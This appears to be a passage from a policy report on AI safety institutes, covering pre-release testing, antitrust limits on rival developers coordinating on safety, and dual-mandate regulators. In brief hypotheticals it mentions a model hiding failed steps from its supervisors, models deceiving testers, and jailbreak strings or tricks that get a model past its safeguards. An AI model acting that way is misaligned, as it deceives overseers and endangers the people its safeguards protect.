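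An institute can download an open-weight model without asking permission, which makes testing easier, but it can do so only after release, when the developer can no longer take the model back. If testers find a dangerous ability in a model that runs on its developer's own servers, the developer can still add safeguards or switch the model off. Testing before release therefore matters more for an open model than for a closed one of the same ability. Testers should also try removing an open model's safeguards first, since anyone who downloads the model can do the same.

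Not every open model needs a test. If equally capable weights are already public, one more release adds little danger, and the institute should spend its time on something else. An exemption for models no more capable than those already public would cover most small open developers, but not one that released the most capable open model in the world, whatever its revenue.

### When a test helps to sell a model

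An exemption from testing can cost a company sales if buyers treat a test as a seal of approval. If the company with $20 million in revenue lost a $4 million bank contract because no institute had tested its model, it would lose twice what the test would have cost.

There is little evidence yet that developers win sales by being tested, but at least one testing company has seen the commercial value of an institute's approval. Scale AI's *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI* advertises in its title that the American institute selected the company. Scale AI offered "model builders of all sizes" a way to test their models once and share the results with institutes around the world. This could help small developers, who wouldn't have to wait for the institute to choose them for testing. It would also bring customers to Scale AI, whose competitors couldn't advertise the institute's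 approval unless it selected them too.

The GDPR study suggests that being named in an institute's reports could help a company sell its AI models. Websites kept their largest suppliers when they were unsure what the law required, and a bank unsure how to judge a model might likewise prefer one from a company named in the reports.

A mandate could reduce this advantage by giving exempt developers the right to request a test. At the price estimated in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a limited audit would cost the $20 million company 1.5% to 3% of its revenue, which it might be willing to pay to win the bank's contract. An institute with too few staff could reserve some places each year for small developers and allocate them by lottery. It could also approve several private testers on published criteria, so no single company controlled access to the official test.

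Governments should require an institute's test in their own contracts only if every bidder has a fair chance to get tested. Otherwise they should accept an equivalent test from another tester.

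## When competition law lets rivals cooperate on safety

Developers could spend less on testing by sharing tests. If five of them jointly bought one $2 million set of unpublished software flaws, instead of each buying its own, they would save $8 million in total. But competition law (antitrust law, in the United States) limits what competitors may agree on. A joint purchase of tests would probably be legal, but a joint promise to release models more slowly might not be, even if its purpose were safety.

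### Agreements that restrain trade

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between companies, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, it would ban almost any contract, since a company that promises its output to one customer can't sell it to another. The Supreme Court has therefore long read it as banning only unreasonable restraints.

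Courts have two ways of deciding whether an agreement is unreasonable, according to Holland & Knight's analysis of an AI slowdown. They treat some agreements as illegal per se, condemning them without asking about their effects. These include agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up a market or restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. They look at what the agreement does, its history and the reasons for it, and weigh its benefits for competition against the harm.

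Whether a court applies the per se rule or the rule of reason usually decides the case. A court could treat an agreement between two developers to train less capable models as a restriction of output and refuse to hear the safety argument. It would probably apply the rule of reason if they built a safety test together and each still decided alone when to release its models.

Even under the rule of reason, a safety argument can fail. The National Society of Professional Engineers had a code of ethics that forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, so clients couldn't compare bids. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true, because Congress had already decided in favour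 of competition. An industry that thought competition too dangerous had to make that argument to Congress.

The Court left room for professional rules that help competition work. A shared test that lets a hospital compare the safety of two models would fit, because it helps the hospital choose. An agreement to stop competing for six months would still be barred, however much it improved safety. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers for poor defendants refused new cases until their fees went up. They argued that better pay would improve their clients' defence, but the Court did not accept this as a justification.

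European and British law have similar bans, but with a written exception. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. It exempts those that improve production or technical progress, as long as consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is necessary, and real competition remains. The United Kingdom's Competition Act 1998 has almost the same rule. Developers could probably defend a shared safety test under this exception. An agreement to slow development would be harder to defend, because many of the people it protected would not be the developers' customers.

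European officials may also need less proof that companies made an agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that the European Commission's acting competition chief, discussing pricing algorithms, emphasised that EU law lets officials pursue collusion by showing that companies exchanged information, even if they made no formal agreement.

### The request for a waiver

Antitrust law might prevent AI labs from agreeing to a coordinated pause, and lawyers saw this problem before Dario Amodei's September essay made it famous. Felstead (2026) warned of it in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, after Anthropic raised the possibility of such a pause.

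In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". According to Holland & Knight, the limits could cover the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei conceded that some of this was "legally challenging". He wanted the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them, which would require it to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

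A waiver for conversations would cover only part of his plan. Two developers could lawfully discuss a limit on training and then break the law by agreeing to it. It is also unclear who could issue one. An agency can promise not to sue, but, as Mondaq points out, it can't create a new exemption from a statute, which only Congress can do.

OpenAI saw less need for an antitrust exemption. Sam Altman wrote that his company did not have to "wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" before starting work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. OpenAI's lobbyist Chris Lehane compared its safety talks with Anthropic and Google to cooperation between airlines, which can warn each other about a faulty part without agreeing to run fewer flights. Lehane was talking about sharing that sort of warning, while Amodei also wanted the companies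 to limit how fast they moved, so both could be right about the law.

In April, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese firms from copying their models. That spring, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, wouldn't comment on the case but said his staff monitored information-sharing among AI companies (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)).

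Stanley Woodward, who was running the division by September, was fairly welcoming. Five days after Amodei's essay, he said that anyone from a frontier laboratory with a concern would get a meeting, and that nobody had asked for one. According to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, he also said the administration was considering whether to update its guidance on sharing cybersecurity information to cover new threats from AI. On 7 October, Koenig reported that AI companies had taken their request for a broad exemption to federal regulators. The chairman of the FTC, which shares responsibility for antitrust law, is hostile to such requests.

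Neither agency seems to have published guidance on AI safety cooperation by early December. The Justice Department issued AI guidance on 3 December, but it concerns how prosecutors judge a company's internal compliance programme (STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026)).

Companies also lack general guidance on working with competitors, because the outgoing Biden administration withdrew the agencies' 2000 guidelines in December 2024. Officials asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 and were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). One research group, ICLE, suggested a 25% market-share threshold for research collaborations, AI Central reports. If the agencies protected only groups below that threshold, the leading AI developers' combined share would probably be too large to qualify.

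A law that set the same limit for every developer would avoid much of this difficulty, because companies could obey it without making agreements with each other. Amodei's September essay called regulation "the most effective method of pacing", as quoted in The American Conservative, since it would also bind companies unwilling to cooperate. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines legislation that includes speed limits on AI that improves itself. A waiver would matter mainly until such a law passed, or if none did.

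### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, hoping to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. They argue that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is much the same point on which the engineers lost in 1978.

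The plaintiffs' main evidence is that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

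A company can publicly support an idea without agreeing with its rivals to carry it out. A court will want evidence that each company made a commitment to the others, for example by accepting a limit on condition that its rivals did the same. The July statement is even weaker evidence of an agreement, because its signatories asked the government to support a global slowdown. The plaintiffs say they don't object to AI companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

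AI subscribers may also struggle to show that they lost anything. In a separate case, consumers claimed that Google's deals to be the default search engine had held back innovation. Judge Rita Lin dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available (Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026)). AI subscribers might likewise have to show that a better model would have reached them sooner. Records listing a launch date that the developer moved after talking to a rival would help them a great deal.

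The court has so far ruled on a side issue. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and to invoke arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed both (Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that a judge had refused to let it separate. By early December, the court seems not to have decided whether the companies made an agreement or whether any agreement was illegal.

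The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself for safety. But a company that delays alone can lose its customers to one that doesn't. Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, argues that it would be more dangerous to let "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies control safety. He has a point, because a private agreement could set a weak limit, exempt whatever its members were already doing, and end whenever one of them left.

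### Guidance, letters and exemptions

Most of the experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November did not want a special exemption for AI, according to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The Chamber had asked whether the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities as ordinary cooperation or give it special protection. The most common answer was that companies needed no exemption but would benefit from guidance.

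The Chamber quotes seven answers without a tally, and a business lobby chose the panel, so this is not a survey of the profession. The reasons are more useful than the head count:

- One expert pointed to a long history of industry groups setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.
- Another thought that AI developers' own behaviour had shown the need for regulation in advance, which an antitrust exemption would not provide.
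- A third objected to weighing safety against competition at all. The *Professional Engineers* decision may forbid it, the agencies lack the expertise, and other social goals could claim the same treatment.
- At least one was open to an exemption, because explicit coordination without one could start a "slippery slope".

The expert who objected to weighing safety against competition preferred guidance partly because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can change a law. That flexibility is a drawback for a company that wants to rely on the guidance. On 8 July 2026, the Justice Department relaunched its business review letters, which tell a company whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan the company has described. Four weeks later, it withdrew a letter it had sent to Institutional Shareholder Services in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz (2026), in *DOJ Revives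 Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). A letter that lasts 39 years is quite useful, but a company can't know in advance how long its own will last, especially when at least three people ran the antitrust division in 2026.

The four main tools protect companies from different opponents.

| Tool | What it covers | Federal agencies | States and private plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 cybersecurity statement | Technical information about cyber threats | Unlikely to object, but can change their policy | Not bound, though a court may find the statement persuasive |
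| Business review letter | One plan that a company has described | The Justice Department states its current intentions and can withdraw the letter | Not bound |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Mainly joint research, joint production and the work of standards bodies | Must argue the case under the rule of reason | Must do the same, and can win only their actual losses if the companies registered the venture |
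| New statutory exemption | Whatever Congress writes into it | Can't sue over exempt conduct | Can't sue under federal law; state law depends on the wording |

Private lawsuits could be expensive for the companies. Suppose a court found that an illegal slowdown had cost 10 million subscribers $1 a month each for six months. Their losses would be $60 million, but federal antitrust law normally triples damages, so the companies would owe $180 million. If the National Cooperative Research and Production Act covered the arrangement and the companies had registered it, they would owe only $60 million. Justice Department guidance would not reduce either figure. State attorneys general can also bring cases independently of the federal government, and some recently have (National Law Review's *DOJ Antitrust Division Defers to State Attorneys General*).

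The 1984 research act would suit five developers who set up a joint laboratory to study why models deceive their testers. It would help less with a slowdown, because it generally leaves out agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture, as a slowdown would. Holland & Knight calls the act's protection partial.

Congress has already written a narrow exemption for a similar problem. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allowed companies to exchange technical information about cyber threats for defensive purposes without breaking antitrust law. It didn't excuse price fixing or exchanges about future competitive plans. An AI version could cover information about dangerous flaws, incidents and defences but exclude release dates. It would not bind the European Commission or the British competition authority.

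Companies may not need a new antitrust exemption for most safety work. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for cooperation than the dispute over a waiver suggests. A developer that doubts this could describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a letter saying it does not intend to challenge the plan. If the department refused, that would be better evidence for an exemption than a general complaint about legal uncertainty.

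### Five exchanges, from safer to riskier

How much protection companies need depends on what they share. Suppose that Alder and Birch are competing developers, each with an unreleased model.

1. Alder discovers that a certain string of text makes its model ignore its safeguards, and warns Birch, whose model may have the same vulnerability. Both can fix the problem, and neither learns anything about the other's plans. This is close to the sharing of cyber threats that the 2014 statement covers.
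2. Alder gives Birch a method for testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. This saves money and makes results easier to compare. The risk is that the two design the method around their own products and then persuade buyers to reject models that can't pass it. Publishing the method would reduce that risk, except where it would help people misuse a model.
3. Alder tells Birch that its unreleased model completed 80% of a set of hacking tasks. Birch, whose model manages 50%, now knows how far behind it is. It might work harder, or it might cut its price before Alder launches. The result may be important for public safety, but Birch isn't the one who most needs it.
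4. Alder tells Birch that it will release the model on 1 March. Birch had planned to rush its own model out in February and can now relax. Testers need to know the date, but it's hard to think of a safety reason for telling a competitor.
5. Alder and Birch agree that neither will train a larger model until both have better safeguards. Each gives up a way of competing in return for the other's promise. A court could treat this as an illegal restriction of output whatever their motives, and it is the kind of agreement that the subscribers allege.

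The order is a guide to legal risk, but the details can change that risk. A warning about a vulnerability becomes riskier if Alder adds that the fix will delay its launch by a month. A two-year-old test result for a model already on sale is fairly harmless. Mondaq advises companies to define a joint project narrowly, limit sensitive exchanges and keep making their own decisions.

Cooperation can also harm companies outside the group. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic set up to look for flaws in critical infrastructure, gives its members exclusive access to the company's Mythos Preview model. According to AI Central, an essay in ProMarket argued that the project might break section 1. Anthropic could reply that it has a good reason to limit access, because anyone who can find security flaws with the model can also exploit them. That would justify excluding a firm with poor security, but not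 excluding one just because it competes with Anthropic. Written membership criteria would make it easier to check why a firm was excluded.

### An institute in the middle

A safety institute can pass on much of what developers need to know without putting them in direct contact. Each developer reports to the institute separately and in confidence. The institute compares the reports, warns anyone in immediate danger, and gives developers only aggregated findings. If Alder reported its hacking result to the institute, officials could tell hospitals and banks to improve their defences. Birch would learn only that at least one new model was much better at hacking, which is all it needs to protect its own systems.

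Aggregation does little to hide each company's results when only a few companies take part. Suppose four developers score an average of 35% on a dangerous task, and the average rises to 40% when a fifth joins the scheme. The five scores must total 200 and the first four total 140, so anyone can work out that the newcomer scored 60%. With only two developers, each could calculate the other's score from the average and its own. The institute could instead report whether at least three models had scored above a certain level, and wait to publish even that until the newest model was on sale. If the danger was urgent, it would have to publish sooner and accept that rivals might guess whose model was responsible.

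The institute could do more harm by giving advice. Suppose it privately recommended that all five developers wait until June to release their next models, and told each one that the others had received the same recommendation. Each developer could then delay without much fear of losing customers. The result would be the same as in the fifth exchange, even though the developers had not spoken to each other.

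Hotel owners in Atlantic City face a lawsuit over a similar arrangement. Guests claim that competing casino-hotels gave current, private data on prices and occupancy to the same software company, knew that the others did too, and largely followed its recommendations. A federal appeals court let the case go ahead in July 2026, according to Legal 500. In August 2025, another appeals court had rejected a similar claim about Las Vegas hotels. According to Mayer Brown, the outcome depended on whether the software pooled competitors' private information. An institute that tests everyone's unreleased models necessarily has such information. British officials are also investigating whether hotel chains shared information through a common data supplier.

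Unlike a software company that sells pricing advice, a public institute doesn't profit from higher prices, and its advice may prevent a disaster. But official involvement doesn't automatically protect the companies it advises. The oil companies in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940) argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to prop up petrol prices and had gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that tacit approval by government employees gave the companies no immunity.

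An institute can avoid most of the competition-law risk by basing its advice to each developer on that developer's own model. It should not tell one company when another's pre-deployment test is due, since that would reveal roughly when the other plans to launch. Advice that applies to everyone should be public, so that small developers get it at the same time as large ones. The institute should also keep records of its contacts with developers, so that a competition authority can check whether staff followed these rules.

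Sometimes a delay might protect the public only if every developer observed it. The institute should then give its evidence to an authority with the legal power to order the delay, because its order could be challenged in court and would bind developers that had refused to cooperate. If no such authority exists, a private understanding arranged by the institute is a poor substitute, since the companies could abandon it at any time and could still be sued for joining it.

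## Promoting an industry and testing it in the same body

A dual mandate requires one body both to promote an industry and to guard against its risks. The US centre comes close to having one, since it tests frontier models and serves as industry's main point of contact in government. Nuclear power, aviation and offshore drilling offer decades of evidence on whether one office can do both jobs.

### Why one goal crowds out another

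Biber's article *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) explains how conflicting goals cause trouble in US federal agencies. Congress delegates work to an agency but can't see everything the agency does, so it rewards what it can see. It may increase the agency's budget for good results or hold an unpleasant hearing over bad ones. If two goals conflict, the agency will put too much effort into the one that is easier to measure or better rewarded, and too little into the other.

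An AI body with a dual mandate can show the results of its promotion work more easily than those of its safety work. Its director's annual report might, for example, list 40 companies that her staff helped and £300 million of export contracts, but it couldn't list the cyber-attacks that never happened because a developer fixed its model. The minister would also hear from the companies how useful the body's staff were, but not from the people whom the fix protected, since they would never know about it.

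In Biber's theory, the distortion appears even without regulatory capture. The director may care about safety exactly as much as the minister does, but the minister can't be sure of that and has to judge her by results. Rules on conflicts of interest therefore won't remove the distortion.

Testing AI products and promoting the industry may help each other most of the time, because customers are more willing to buy a product that someone has tested. The two goals conflict when testing reveals a problem that would delay a launch. A dual mandate could therefore look harmless for years and still distort the few decisions that matter most.

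Biber's main example is the US Forest Service, which must supply timber and also protect wildlife. Timber is easier to count than rare animals, which are hard even to find. As timber became more valuable, the service increasingly reopened land it had closed to loggers. In 1964 Congress took over the power to create or abolish wilderness areas. But Congress had also asked for more timber when it set the service's budget. Biber concedes that an agency that neglects one of its goals may be doing what its masters want.

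### Three American cases

Under a 1954 law (summarised in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Governing Legislation*), the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) developed and produced nuclear weapons, developed civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. During the 1960s, a growing number of critics said the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment were too weak. President Ford signed a law on 11 October 1974 that split the AEC in two, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the agencies that inherited its work. The NRC took over safety, and another agency, later part of the Department of Energy, took over research and development.

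The dual mandate is a plausible cause. The critics complained of the kind of neglect that Biber's theory predicts, and the official history on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's website says that supporters of nuclear power agreed with them about separating the two jobs. But the same history calls the AEC's task difficult, "especially in a new industry". An agency responsible only for safety might also have written weak rules, because nobody yet had much experience running reactors. The history is also not a neutral source, since the NRC replaced the AEC.

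Congress changed the mandate of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) without breaking up the agency. A 1958 law had required the FAA to promote civil aviation while regulating its safety. According to Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?*, critics argued after ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in May 1996 that the promotional duty might compromise safety. That October, Congress used the *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996* to remove language about promoting aviation, the article reports.

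In 1996 Congress ended the FAA's duty to encourage air commerce as such but kept its duty to encourage aviation. According to a note in the U.S. Code, the 1996 Act inserted the words "safety of" before "air commerce" in the title of one section. In the 2000 edition, which Biber quotes, that section still told the head of the FAA to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce". In 2009 Biber still listed the FAA among the agencies with conflicting goals.

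The case against combining promotion and safety in one mandate is weakest for the FAA. Congress changed the FAA's mandate within five months of the crash, which shows how worried it was but not what caused the crash. Better evidence would be a record of the FAA rejecting a safety measure because it would have slowed the airlines' growth. The FAA's later safety record can't show whether the mandate affected safety either, because Congress changed so little of the wording.

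The Minerals Management Service (MMS), created in 1982, collected the government's revenue from offshore oil leases and oversaw safety on the rigs. On 20 April 2010, a well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 workers. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes a national commission's conclusion that MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from the start. Of the three cases, this one fits Biber's theory best, because MMS could count its revenue in dollars but had no such measure of the accidents it prevented.

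MMS was the product of an earlier reform. Danielle Brian of the watchdog group POGO said in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian* that the government had created it because royalty collection was "buried" in another agency. The reformers moved this neglected task out of that agency but put it in the same office as safety inspections. Brian thought MMS largely saw itself as the industry's partner.

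After the explosion, the Interior Department divided safety, revenue collection and leasing among separate offices. Six years later, the Chemical Safety Board (2016) was still stressing the importance of an independent regulator, and it listed inadequate funding for staff as a separate problem.

A lack of money and expertise may explain as much of the failure as the dual mandate does. The commission also found that MMS lacked resources, technical expertise and adequate rules. *MMS shortcomings changed government response to Macondo well spill* (Snow, 2010) reported that the government brought in more experts from industry and other agencies once it became clear how limited MMS's scientific knowledge was. The dual mandate could have contributed to this lack of expertise, since an agency that depends on its revenue has less reason to hire engineers. But an underfunded agency responsible only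 for safety might have missed the same warning signs.

Politicians' wishes are another possible cause. Carrigan, in *Reform in Real Time*, points out that before the spill, reformers had wanted to streamline oil and gas management, and perhaps put all of it in one body. Even before engineers capped the well, attention had shifted back to encouraging exploration. If elected officials wanted more drilling, they could have put pressure on a separate safety agency too. Splitting MMS removed a conflict inside one office but did not remove the pressure from elected officials.

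These cases can't show how often dual mandates fail, because people remember them for what went wrong. The same is true of the examples in Carrigan's book on the subject, which the Cato Institute's review, *Structured to Fail*, lists as MMS, the US Federal Reserve and the Japanese agency that both promoted and oversaw nuclear power. Biber thinks every federal agency has several goals, so many must manage the conflict without a famous disaster. The American record is good evidence that a dual mandate can weaken safety work, but we can't reliably use it to estimate how much.

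### What a purely protective body would lose

Defenders of mixed mandates point out that firms are more open with a body that helps them. An engineer at an AI company might discover that its model sometimes hides failed steps from the people supervising it. The engineer might call the government's testers the same day if they only wrote standards, but if they could fine the company, its lawyers would want to review the finding first. Araujo and colleagues made a similar point about the first safety institutes.

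This is a good argument for testers who can't punish companies, but a weak one for testers who also promote the industry. The engineer needs to know that the testers won't fine the company, but she doesn't need them to help it win contracts abroad. A duty to promote the industry could reduce candour, because a small developer may tell less to officials who are helping its largest rival.

Some promotional work belongs with testing. The engineers who know how to test a model are also the best people to write a standard that helps customers compare models, and there aren't enough of them for two offices. Biber gives an extreme example of a bad split, in which separate agencies would run logging, mining and grazing on the same land. But lobbying a foreign government against regulation doesn't require knowing how to test a model, so the trade ministry could take over that work with little harm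 to testing.

The more serious objection is that a body responsible only for safety may ignore the harm it causes, such as deaths that go unnoticed when a useful medical tool reaches hospitals late. This is Biber's problem in reverse, because the neglected goal is now securing the benefits of AI.

Congress faced a similar problem with agencies that built roads and dams and paid too little attention to the environment. A law that took effect in 1970 made federal agencies study the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead. A law could likewise require a safety institute to publish an estimate of what a delay would cost before recommending one. The requirement should apply only to delays, because such duties can create a lot of paperwork. By 2002, Biber notes, federal agencies were writing about 500 full environmental statements and 50,000 shorter assessments a year.

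### Ranked objectives in Britain

A law can compromise between a dual mandate and a purely protective one by giving a body two goals and saying which comes first. Britain did this in 2023 for the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how firms treat customers. Their secondary objective is to advance the growth and international competitiveness of the British economy, including its financial industry, but only in ways that fit their main objectives. If two rules would protect depositors equally well, the regulator should choose the one that does more for growth.

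A looser growth duty covers many other British regulators. Under a 2015 law, they must "have regard to" the desirability of promoting economic growth and act only when needed and in proportion, as the UK government's *Government response to the Regulating for Growth consultation* explains. They must therefore consider growth, but it has no fixed rank above or below their other work. The duty took effect in 2017, and the government later promised to extend it to the water, energy and communications regulators.

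The main complaint in reviews so far is that the goals are unclear. The subtitle of *Growing pains* (2025), a House of Lords report by the Financial Services Regulation Committee, includes "clarity and culture change required". When the Lords debated it the following March, Lord Vaux said that growth in finance clearly adds to the economy because the industry is so large, but that the objective was much less clear when applied to the wider economy (Parallel Parliament, *Secondary International Competitiveness and Growth Objective (FSR Committee Report) Debate*, 2026). David Bailey of the Prudential Regulation Authority was similarly cautious in July 2026, saying in *The role of research in Prudential Regulation* that his speech offered no "definitive answers" on how financial regulation affects growth.

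Economy-wide growth may therefore be so hard to measure that it does not crowd out safety in the way Biber describes. But a regulator that has to show results may look for something easier to count, such as new firms or faster approvals. The 2023 law, as reproduced by Better Regulation, required both regulators to report to the Treasury twice in the first two years on what they had done for growth and competitiveness. By Biber's reasoning, such reports strengthen a secondary goal without changing its legal rank.

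The broader growth duty has changed what regulators say they do. The National Audit Office's *DBT and HMT must improve support for regulators to kickstart economic growth* (DBT is the business department and HMT the Treasury) reported that nearly three-quarters of the regulators surveyed said they were taking specific steps to carry it out. The government plainly wanted more. It has started at least ten programmes to cut the cost of regulation since 2005, according to the National Audit Office's *Regulating for growth* (2026).

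In June 2026, a parliamentary committee found that the business department couldn't confirm that the latest programme was on track. The committee wanted ministers to acknowledge the trade-offs and tell regulators how much risk to accept, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2026). The same instruction could help AI testers, because without it a minister can publicly demand faster releases and then blame the testers when something goes wrong.

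By July 2026, the government was planning a bill that would require regulators to actively support growth, with formal guidance from ministers and new reporting duties (Regulation Tomorrow's *Regulation Action Plan progress report July 2026* (2026)). Carr thinks a stronger duty is unlikely to change regulators' decisions unless other things change too (*The Regulating For Growth Bill*, 2026). If he is right, a growth duty may harm safety less than critics fear, but it may also help growth less than ministers hope. The guidance from ministers could matter more than the duty because it can be far more specific.

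The government still puts safety first where a failure could be disastrous. It plans to give the Bank of England a secondary objective to support innovation in payments while keeping financial stability as the priority, according to Mondaq's *Bank Of England To Receive New Secondary Objective To Support Payments Innovation*. It's too early to say whether ranking objectives this way works, because banking crises are rare and three years without one would prove very little.

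### One finding under four designs

Larch is an imaginary national champion, a company that its government backs to compete abroad. Just before Larch launches a new model, government testers find that a simple trick gets the model to help attack hospital software. They estimate a 0.1% to 5% chance that this will lead to £10 billion of damage. Larch could add a filter in one week, which would remove 90% of the risk, or retrain the model in six weeks, which would remove 99%. Each week of delay would cost Larch £20 million.

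| Decision | Cost of delay | Expected damage if the chance is 0.1% | Expected damage if the chance is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | Nothing | £10 million | £500 million |
| Add the filter | £20 million | £1 million | £50 million |
| Retrain | £120 million | £100,000 | £5 million |

On these figures, the filter is the best choice unless the chance of disaster is below about 0.2%. Retraining is never worth the extra £100 million, because it prevents at most another £45 million of expected damage. We assume that the law allows someone in government to order a delay.

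**Equal goals.** A body that must promote the industry and protect the public equally could do this arithmetic and order the filter. But Larch and the minister will both remind the director of the £20 million, while the chance of disaster is only an estimate. Under pressure, she can adopt the 0.1% figure and let the launch go ahead without lying, because the figure is within her own testers' range. The public might never learn that she had made a trade-off.

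If the mandate puts safety first, the director can consider cost only when choosing between fixes that are safe enough. If the standard is to remove at least 90% of the risk, both fixes qualify, and her secondary duty leads her to the cheaper filter. If the standard is 95%, only retraining qualifies, and Larch loses another £100 million. Ranking the goals doesn't set the standard. Biber found the same gap in the law on national parks, where Congress put conservation first but left the Park Service to decide how much tourism was too much. Ministers or legislators should therefore set the standard before they know whose model it will delay.

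If testing and promotion were split between separate bodies, a safety body with no duty to weigh costs would probably demand retraining, and a trade ministry would object. Someone above them both, perhaps the prime minister, would have to choose. Biber warns that whoever coordinates two such agencies inherits the conflict between their goals. Separation would still help, because the testers would have recorded their finding before the bargaining began, and voters can remove a prime minister. But a two-week argument would cost Larch £40 million, twice as much as the week it needs to add the filter.

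**A separate competition review.** The safety body decides, and a competition authority checks how the decision affects Larch's rivals. The authority might discover that a smaller developer had to retrain its model for six weeks in March because of the same flaw, and ask why a filter is good enough for Larch. Safety experts who look at one model at a time could easily miss such favouritism. Biber describes one version of this oversight in which the second agency can only comment and another in which it can block the decision. The power to block would let competition officials reopen a safety question they aren't trained to answer, and it could lead to lawsuits. A published comment within five working days would be much less burdensome, although the safety body could ignore it.

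A legislature could combine the best parts of these designs. The testing body would put safety first and choose the cheapest fix that met the standard, the trade ministry would promote the industry, and the competition authority would comment publicly. Under a 90% standard, Larch would add the filter and launch a week late, and the testing body would have to explain why Larch's smaller rival had waited six weeks.

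## The US centre: a mandate without a statute

Congress has never put the US centre's tasks into law, so the Commerce Department can rewrite them at any time. It has done so thoroughly once, in June 2025. During 2026 the White House changed the centre's leadership, publications and place in government, while the official task list stayed almost the same.

### Three names, two task lists

The centre began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. It signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024, according to a timeline on the wiki EA Crux Project. President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI in January 2025 but kept the institute open. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and NIST (2025) confirmed that it would stay inside NIST. The Commerce Department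 complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", as quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Robertson's *US removes ‘safety’ from AI Safety Institute* described a shift away from overall safety. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

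The second renaming mostly changed the vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 the White House issued an executive order on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). NIST updated its general AI page, *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017), the next day. By 12 October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

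The first column below describes work that NIST lists among the centre's publications and agreements. The other two columns follow the official task lists.

| | AI Safety Institute, 2023–25 | CAISI, June 2025 | CAISSI, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | Voluntary testing agreements and draft guidance for developers | "Primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research | The same |
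| Standards | Draft guidelines on managing AI risks | Security guidelines, and help for industry with voluntary standards, together with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory | The same, with "NIST staff" in place of the laboratory |
| American models | Tests before release, some with the British institute | Unclassified tests for national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" | The same |
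| Foreign models | No tests on NIST's list | Tests of rivals' capabilities, and a search for backdoors and foreign influence | The same |
| Work abroad | Helped launch a network of safety institutes | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and ensure US dominance of standards | The same |

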